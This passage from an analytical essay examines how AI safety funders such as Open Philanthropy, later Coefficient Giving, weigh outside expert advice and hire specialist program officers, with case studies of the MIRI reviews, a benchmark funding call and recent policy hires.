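His other complaint was that staff could easily ignore outside advice. A grantmaker who overrules a manager may face consequences at work, and perhaps socially, but a consultant whose advice is ignored will probably never find out. The funder can still truthfully say that it consulted experts.

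The complaints that advisers have too much influence and too little are consistent if influence depends more on friendship than on experience. However, Green-Lowe gave no count of advisers and no example of a funder rejecting a senior expert's recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender's deference to "DC people" shows that advice sometimes carries great weight, but not whether those people deserved it.

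Grantmakers have to rely on others. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) told potential recruits that they would know one or two areas particularly well at best and would "have to defer a decent amount". Muehlhauser's governance team at Open Philanthropy could presumably have found senior lobbyists to consult, but it is not publicly known whether it did so for Green-Lowe's application.

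### Written scores and recorded reasons

Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to adopt written scoring criteria like those he had used for homelessness services. Where possible, the scores would depend on things anyone could count, such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend at least $600,000 a year designing and explaining such criteria for AI governance, using only a twentieth of a typical foundation's overheads.

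One grantmaker replied that applicants would game the targets. If a funder rewarded meetings with congressional offices, groups might arrange hundreds of meetings with staff who had no influence over AI policy. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could score the quality of the meetings too. He compared the criteria to a food inspector's checklist, which restaurants can satisfy only by washing the dishes and throwing out old food. He also doubted that gaming a five-page set of criteria would be worth a group's time for a $1 million grant.

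The comparison is weaker than it looks because people agree on what a clean dish is and why it matters, whereas only someone who knows a committee can judge whether a meeting with its aide was useful. A funder would therefore need political expertise to apply the criteria as well as to write them. MIRI's experience suggests a similar difficulty in research. Scoring its work on mathematical difficulty would have penalised the simple ideas that Yudkowsky expected to be most valuable and encouraged MIRI to submit its most impressive papers instead of the ones it considered most important.

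A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund gave Green-Lowe a different answer, saying that no functional fund anywhere used formal criteria, but Green-Lowe easily found mainstream foundations that did. The manager also made the better point that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. A single list of weights would suppress those differences, though each manager could publish a separate list, as Green-Lowe suggested.

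Another manager had once proposed a common unit for comparing research with advocacy, the "micro-doom", equal to a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and used qualitative judgement instead. Green-Lowe thought that even rough figures would help to separate grants that differed by a factor of ten. That seems right for projects with similar aims, but figures comparing a theorem with a lobbying campaign would mostly reflect the grantmaker's opinion of theory and lobbying.

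Scoring everything also takes time, which investigators are already short of. Recording rejected advice would take much less time, since each case would need only a paragraph. Green-Lowe complained that funders did not seem to require grantmakers to note when they went against an expert and explain why. Over several years, funders could see from these notes which advisers had been right.

In its account of the 2017 MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy stated that it was acting against the balance of its technical advice and explained why. A funder could keep similar notes privately to avoid embarrassing applicants. The main weakness is that staff who dislike explaining themselves might stop consulting people likely to disagree. The notes would therefore have to list everyone staff consulted and the reasons for choosing them.

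### When advice helped

Advice was most useful when the funder asked questions the adviser was equipped to answer. Before the MIRI reviews, Beckstead divided the questions between external reviewers and technical advisers. The external reviewers were to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the theory of reasoning. The technical advisers were to judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's own programme and how much similar results would reduce the danger from AI. The external reviewers gave MIRI specific findings that it could check and often accepted. The question about danger led to a difference of outlook that more reviews would probably not have resolved.

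Even long conversations did not guarantee that both sides understood the question. Midway through the investigation, Dewey wrote a summary of MIRI's views, and Soares found many misunderstandings in it that he had not suspected. Soares later regretted not asking Dewey to restate his arguments much earlier. A funder could routinely have the adviser or investigator summarise the applicant's case and let the applicant correct the summary before anyone gives a verdict.

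Finding qualified reviewers is harder, because a funder that doesn't know a field may not know who is good at it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy relied partly on an existing adviser's opinion of the enthusiastic reviewer. That is reasonable within machine learning, where its advisers knew the leading researchers. The same advisers could not have identified the outstanding experts on accident liability, so a funder entering law would need to start outside its own circle, such as with a law faculty or a professional association.

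Independence was hard to achieve in so small a community. One applicant in the 2015 competition was Open Philanthropy's paid scientific adviser and a friend of several of its staff, and five had connections with an Oxford institute where Beckstead was a research associate. Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed all of this. The 2016 review of MIRI was still critical, perhaps because eight of the twelve reviewers came from outside Open Philanthropy's group of advisers. Advice that friends give privately about a rival lobbying group, without a written report, lacks the safeguard of outside reviewers.

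Advisers also need enough influence to change the grant. The 2015 panel had that influence because Open Philanthropy had agreed in principle to add money and used the panel's ranking to decide how much. Before the MIRI review, staff had not said how the verdict would affect the amount. They could have decided, for example, that MIRI would qualify for $1.5 million a year if advisers judged both its progress and its relevance favourably, and for a smaller sum if they judged both unfavourably.

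A review on that scale takes too much work for most applications. Dewey's 100 hours alone are about an eighteenth of a working year, and a grantmaker expected to move $30 million a year would have to recommend about $1.7 million in that time. Such a review makes more sense for a whole field than for one applicant. For instance, a funder that commissioned a review of what liability law could contribute to AI safety could use the findings to assess every legal proposal it received and to decide which others to seek out.

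## Specialist program officers: who was hired and what followed

Funders hire specialist program officers for their professional experience in fields the funders don't know well. A funder with such an officer doesn't need to commission a new review for every proposal. The officer can also notice what the field lacks, which funders seldom ask outside advisers about. AI safety funders began looking for more of these officers in 2025. Most of the appointments are too recent to judge by results, and outsiders can rarely tell which employee recommended a grant. Technical research is the exception, because Open Philanthropy expanded its staff there early enough for its giving to change visibly.

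### The technical team and its 2025 call

By December 2024, Favaloro had hired some junior grantmakers for the new technical team, which was to work alongside Cotra. Mendel, an early recruit to technical grantmaking, came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and had degrees in physics and mathematics, according to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel* page.

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research. It expected to spend about $40 million in five months, as much as the technical team had given in all of 2024. In the call, now on Coefficient Giving's website, it warned applicants that the choice of areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Staff expected to fund some work outside these areas but gave priority to work within them.

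Staff also marked eight areas as favourites, all of which involve attacking, testing or looking inside today's kind of AI model. They set a high bar for three others: designing more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the dangers of powerful AI, and entirely new ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. A philosopher would most naturally apply for the conceptual work. We would expect this pattern if the expertise argument were right, but staff may also have learned from experience that conceptual proposals are usually weaker, and technical advisers helped them choose the areas. Still, staff themselves gave familiarity as a reason, so it presumably had some effect.

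Once the new staff were in place, technical grants grew much faster than governance grants. The technical team gave more than $150 million in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* by MATS, a fellowship programme that offers training places with the team. The governance team gave over $140 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. If Green-Lowe's earlier figure for governance spending is roughly right, technical grants rose from less than half the governance total to slightly above it in about a year.

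So money did follow staff, but the new grantmakers brought extra working hours as well as technical knowledge. These totals don't show how much each contributed, or how much of the money went out through the call. Coefficient Giving still had only three technical grantmakers when it advertised for more people after the call.

Mendel has since moved to Coefficient's special projects team, which offers an unusual chance to test the effect of one person's knowledge. A colleague credited Mendel with improving the technical team's grants in interpretability and theory. If those fields received a smaller share of the team's money after the move, while its budget and strategy stayed the same, that would be more direct evidence for the expertise argument than any staff census. The effect would be smaller if Mendel still advises former colleagues.

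### The cost of depth: Cotra's benchmark programme

Cotra had tried a much narrower approach a year earlier. In late 2023 she opened a call for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that measure what AI systems can do. She wanted benchmarks for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little help, rather than for chatbots. Good benchmarks would give early warning if agents were about to become highly capable.

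Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this call for benchmark proposals was by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical call Open Philanthropy had issued at the time. She listed the properties of a good benchmark and gave examples of good and bad ones. The application form asked for the details she thought would best predict whether a benchmark would be informative. She mainly advised applicants to make their tasks far more realistic and far harder, and warned that tasks they considered hard enough probably weren't. A grantmaker who knew less about the subject might have funded the same people but couldn't have given them this advice before they designed their projects.

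The call led to $25 million in grants. A broader companion call, for other evidence about AI's effects on the world, from randomised trials to surveys, led to another $2 million to $3 million. The call suited to computer scientists therefore distributed about ten times as much as the one best suited to economists and other social scientists. Benchmarks may have cost more or attracted more good applicants. But Cotra had also spent years studying when powerful AI might arrive, a question the benchmarks addressed, so her research interests probably influenced this money more than her degree did.

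She was fairly happy with the programme. The broader approach she gave up might have moved twice as much money, but whether it would have done more good depends on what happens to money a grantmaker doesn't spend. Suppose the funding bar is one unit of good per dollar, and the broad approach would produce grants averaging 1.2 units per dollar. If unspent money goes to other projects that just meet the bar, each dollar granted under the broad approach does 0.2 units more good than it would have done unspent. The narrow programme, spending half as much, would match that total gain if its grants averaged 1.4 units per dollar, only 17 percent better than the broad grants. If unspent money does no good, the narrow grants would have to average 2.4 units per dollar, twice as good as the broad ones.

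Muehlhauser's account suggests a threshold in between. He wrote that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have granted usually goes unspent for another year. A year's delay does more harm if powerful AI is close, so short timelines strengthen the case for breadth. No one has published an estimate of how much good the benchmark grants did, so it isn't possible to tell whether they passed either threshold.

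Cotra also found it hard to delegate her judgement. Several colleagues worked on the call part-time, and she thought she might have got through the grants faster alone. She was a perfectionist manager, and recruiting was difficult because she needed people who already believed in an approach she hadn't fully worked out. In her recruitment post *New roles on my team*, she described her team as probably even more short-staffed than the organisation's other teams working on catastrophic risks.

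She took a break from work in September 2024 and later said that her attempt at a more deeply reasoned programme was "not a wild success". Open Philanthropy continued to pursue the subject after her leadership ended, and by early 2025 it had opened another call for proposals, for better ways of testing AI capabilities.

### Policy, communications and security

Green-Lowe reported that Open Philanthropy hired a real governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision against the Center for AI Policy. He probably meant Melanie Harris. She had spent more than seven years in the US government, including at the White House budget office and on the House Armed Services Committee staff, according to Coefficient Giving's *Melanie Harris* page. Harris had also worked in government relations, which is closer to the advocacy experience Green-Lowe wanted.

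Harris's title is senior policy adviser, not program officer. Someone in that position may improve many grants without leading any, so their effect is hard to trace. Two other senior policy advisers joined in spring 2026. One had advised a congressman who worked on AI legislation, and the other was a former British diplomat who had led work on international AI policy at Amazon, according to Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* and *Pavan Chima* pages. These advisers are employees, so grantmakers should find it harder to ignore them than the occasional outside consultants Green-Lowe complained about.

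Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June 2025. Green-Lowe welcomed both funders' efforts but thought one or two experts were too few to evaluate a whole field of advocacy proposals. No known grant can be traced to Longview's post.

Coefficient Giving was more explicit about wanting outsiders when it was hiring someone to make grants for communications about AI. Its job ad, *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, which closed in January 2026, required at least five years' experience in communications, advocacy or campaigns, or ten for the senior post. Coefficient did not require grantmaking experience and expected many of its strongest candidates to be new to philanthropy. It preferred but did not require some familiarity with AI.

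The job went to Samantha Wright, who had funded climate communications after spending over a decade building campaigns in film and other media, according to Coefficient Giving. Hazell, a generalist, had already led some of Coefficient's communications grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell* page. Comparing the communications grants made before and after Wright arrived in June 2026 could eventually show what a specialist adds, if the budget and strategy don't change too much.

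The largest change in policy came in July 2026, when Caleb Watney took charge of Coefficient's work on US AI policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology policy that Open Philanthropy supported from its early days. Muehlhauser, who previously ran the portfolio, helped recruit him and now works mainly on other areas of AI governance. The new team sought grantmakers with technical knowledge, a talent for starting policy organisations, or an understanding of how political coalitions form (Coefficient Giving, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*).

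Coefficient had also advertised in May for a China specialist, an information security specialist and several kinds of US policy specialist, including a political strategist who had run or funded advocacy campaigns. The China specialist had to speak fluent Mandarin and know the country's politics, business or recent history well. In *More on Deferral*, Lawsen urged people who knew machine learning, computer hardware or information security to apply to the governance team. Coefficient wanted more technical people on this team, although AI safety funders are commonly criticized for having too many.

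| Area | Appointment or search | Earlier grants in the area | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | New team from late 2024 | $40 million in 2024 | Over $150 million in 2025 |
| US policy, Coefficient | Adviser in April 2025, Watney in July 2026 | Yes, under Muehlhauser | No grants traced to either appointment |
| AI policy, Longview | Advertised in June 2025 | Yes | No grants traced to the post |
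| Communications | Wright in June 2026 | Yes, some led by Hazell | No grants traced to Wright |
| Information security | Advertised in May 2026 | A research centre at RAND, training and other field-building, and several benchmarks | No grants traced to the post |
| China | Advertised in May 2026 | Not specified | No grants traced to the post |

In every area where the earlier record is clear, the funder was making grants before it looked for a specialist. This counts against the strictest version of the expertise argument, that grantmakers can't fund what they haven't studied. Generalists can evidently start funding a field, though they may choose worse projects or find fewer of them. Strategy also seems to influence hiring, as well as the reverse, since Coefficient advertised for security experts after deciding that AI security was important.

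### How a specialist can introduce a new skew

Hiring a specialist can reduce a bias against one field but leave others worse off. In the worked example, the grantmaker funds 13 percent of familiar proposals and 1.3 percent of unfamiliar ones. Suppose machine learning is familiar, law and economics are unfamiliar, and the grantmaker receives the same number of proposals, of the same quality, from each field. It then hires a lawyer who judges legal proposals as accurately as the existing staff judge machine learning ones.

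If money is plentiful, the bar stays at 1 and the approval rate for legal proposals rises to 13 percent. Economists still get 1.3 percent of their proposals funded, although their share of all grants falls from 8 to 5 percent. If the funder can afford only as many grants as before, it must raise the bar to about 1.27. The approval rate for economics then falls to 0.2 percent, so economists lose more than four-fifths of the grants they received before the funder hired a lawyer. Coefficient currently has more money than staff time, so the first result is probably closer to its situation. The second is a greater concern for a smaller funder with a fixed budget.

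Specialists also have opinions about which methods a field should use. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme in 1932. Robert Kohler's history *Partners in Science* (1991) describes how Weaver moved the programme from general support for the sciences towards experimental biology. That choice doesn't fit the simple argument that specialists fund their own disciplines, but Weaver particularly liked biology that used the methods of physics and chemistry, such as X-ray studies of large molecules.

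This approach helped to create molecular biology, a name Weaver popularised. His background may therefore have directed money towards excellent work that most biologists would have missed, but it also gave naturalists and theorists of whole organisms less chance of support. The success of molecular biology doesn't show what those people would have done with the money, so the funding could still have been skewed.

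The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors similar freedom. David Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around the idea that developers should be able to prove mathematically that an AI system will keep risks within agreed limits. Such a proof needs a formal model of the part of the world where the system will operate, so the programme supported mathematicians and programming language specialists whom an ordinary machine learning grantmaker might never have approached. It brought new disciplines into AI safety because Dalrymple saw a use for them, and directors with other technical ideas would have recruited different ones. Researchers who doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough would have had little reason to apply.

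Giving one expert discretion can also protect proposals that a committee would reject. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, program directors see outside reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018) found that directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer was very enthusiastic. An average score would have hidden that enthusiasm. Their later paper, *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), examined how directors manage the projects they fund, including by changing milestones and budgets or stopping work early.

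The ARPA-E evidence supports combining a specialist's discretion with outside reviews. The reviews record what other experts thought, so the agency can see when a director departs from their views. A director who knows the field can also tell whether a project is in trouble for ordinary reasons or because the idea was bad. Neither study shows that discretion produces better technology in the long run. ARPA-E usually employs its directors for only a few years, which limits how long one person's preferences can shape a programme. AI safety funders have no comparable rule.

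Watney's appointment carries some of the same risks. He knows the Washington policy world well, but he worked mostly in think tanks before joining Coefficient. If he mainly funds think tanks because he can recognise good ones, lobbyists will be no better off than they were under a grantmaker with a research background. His team is looking for people who understand coalitions, which may counteract this. Coefficient also funded his former organisation, so someone other than Watney will need to judge any new grant to that organisation.

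### Why specialists are hard to recruit

Part-time grantmakers tend to leave sooner, but few qualified people want the job full time. Part of the reason, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026), is that people who can see what AI safety lacks usually already have important jobs in it. An expert from another profession has to give up a career for one whose skills may not transfer to other work. Grantmaking is also often confidential, so it is hard to build a public record that would impress a law faculty or a security company.

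Pay is probably a smaller obstacle to hiring at Coefficient than elsewhere. In 2026 it offered program officers in its catastrophic risks division $225,000 to $280,000. Few think tanks or universities can match that, though a leading AI company can pay a security engineer or machine learning researcher far more. The Long-Term Future Fund found high salaries harder to offer, because people involved with nonprofits worry about self-dealing.

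Coefficient still attracted over 1,500 applicants in its May 2026 hiring round, according to a rejection email that a critic posted in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. The critic considered the supposed shortage imaginary, but the number alone doesn't prove that, since the round covered many posts in AI safety and biosecurity, and most applicants may have lacked the necessary skills.

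According to that email, successful candidates tended to have meaningful exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a neighbouring field. They also did well on a written assignment that rewarded comfort with expected value and the organisation's analytical style of writing. These criteria are sensible for generalists, but Coefficient used the same process to assess candidates for all the teams, including its China, security and US policy specialists. A campaign strategist with twenty years' experience might do badly on such a test and still be an excellent judge of campaigns. Coefficient's separate search for a communications specialist put less weight on knowing AI safety and seems better suited to finding outsiders.

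Muehlhauser also said that Coefficient ends hiring rounds with posts unfilled when candidates fall below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce. Commenters replied that it should hire more managers, or accept slightly weaker grantmakers if the alternative is leaving millions of dollars unspent. Both suggestions have some merit, but a weak specialist's mistakes may do particular harm because colleagues who don't know the field can't easily spot them. Cotra's experience suggests that adding staff can also slow the work for a while.

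Funders can reduce the risk by trying people out. Through MATS, fellows can help investigate grants and propose new projects under a mentor on Coefficient's technical team. This is an inexpensive way to assess a future grantmaker, but MATS looks for qualifications such as research papers and earlier AI safety training, so it will mostly produce more staff with the same background. A similar placement for a practising lawyer or economist would do more to widen the range of expertise.

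### Generalists, foundation staff and specialists

Muehlhauser's best evidence for generalists comes from his own team. He named four people he had hired straight from university, during graduate study or soon after it. He wrote that all four moved a great deal of money and contributed to the team's strategy in their first 18 months. But he thought that posts such as China or information security required several years' experience, and that a team can take only so many beginners before it needs more managers.

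Three of the four had already worked on AI safety or governance. Hazell had been a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. So had Catherine Brewer, who had also helped run a student AI safety group at Oxford, according to Coefficient Giving. Nick Gabrieli had studied how to steer language models and how companies might capture their regulators, according to Coefficient's *Nick Gabrieli* page. They were generalists in that they worked across many subjects, but they came from the small community Coefficient already knew.

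Hazell later led grant investigations in legal research, technical governance, training, tests of AI capabilities and communications. A funder would need several specialists to cover all these areas. This shows how productive a generalist can be, but the amount of money someone moves is a poor measure of whether it went to the right projects. Muehlhauser was also judging people he had chosen. A better test would compare the results of their grants with the results of grants made by specialists in the same fields.

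In its May 2026 advertisement, Coefficient Giving said that many of the most effective grantmakers on its biosecurity team had no background in biology, although it valued subject expertise for work where AI and biology meet. This is again the employer's own judgement, but it suggests that intelligent outsiders can learn enough biology to make good grants, at least when they have experts to consult.

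According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers have to judge both the plan and the people who will carry it out, and expertise in a field helps more with the plan. Experience of hiring and managing can matter more when judging people. Knowledge of the field still helps there, since it takes some knowledge of Washington to tell whether the founder of a think tank will impress politicians. But the distinction explains how a generalist with good advisers could do well without having studied a field.

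It also supports Green-Lowe's proposal to pair experienced foundation grantmakers with part-time technical advisers. This should work best for applications in established disciplines, where a funder can find independent reviewers. It would keep AI safety experts, who are scarce, from having to become full-time administrators. The grantmaker would still need a basic understanding of AI risk to choose the advisers.

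The arrangement is less suitable for active grantmaking, because a foundation grantmaker can improve an existing organisation but may not notice that AI safety needs a new one. Coefficient Giving recognised this when it sought a specialist in AI companies' safety policies in late 2025. It expected the person to spend most of their time designing projects and finding people to run them, and required at least three years of relevant experience. According to Coefficient Giving's *Ben Goldhaber* page, Goldhaber joined another Coefficient team in April 2026 to work on the governance of AI companies, after helping to start new organisations and grow an AI safety research hub.

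Kim suggests having some people decide what the field needs and write detailed plans to meet those needs, so that grantmakers would only have to judge whether an applicant could carry out a plan. The Institute for Progress already does something similar. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, and it helps find someone to lead the project. An economist or historian could contribute an idea this way without leaving a university post. But the people choosing which ideas to develop would need broad expertise, or the bias would only move to an earlier stage.

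A funder can staff different fields differently. Each grantmaker in Coefficient's catastrophic risks division is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. By that standard, American policy or information security can easily keep a specialist busy, but history probably can't, because even a generous funder might find only $1 million or $2 million worth of good projects a year. The smallest disciplines will therefore depend on generalists and outside advisers unless funders share a specialist or employ one for a limited time.
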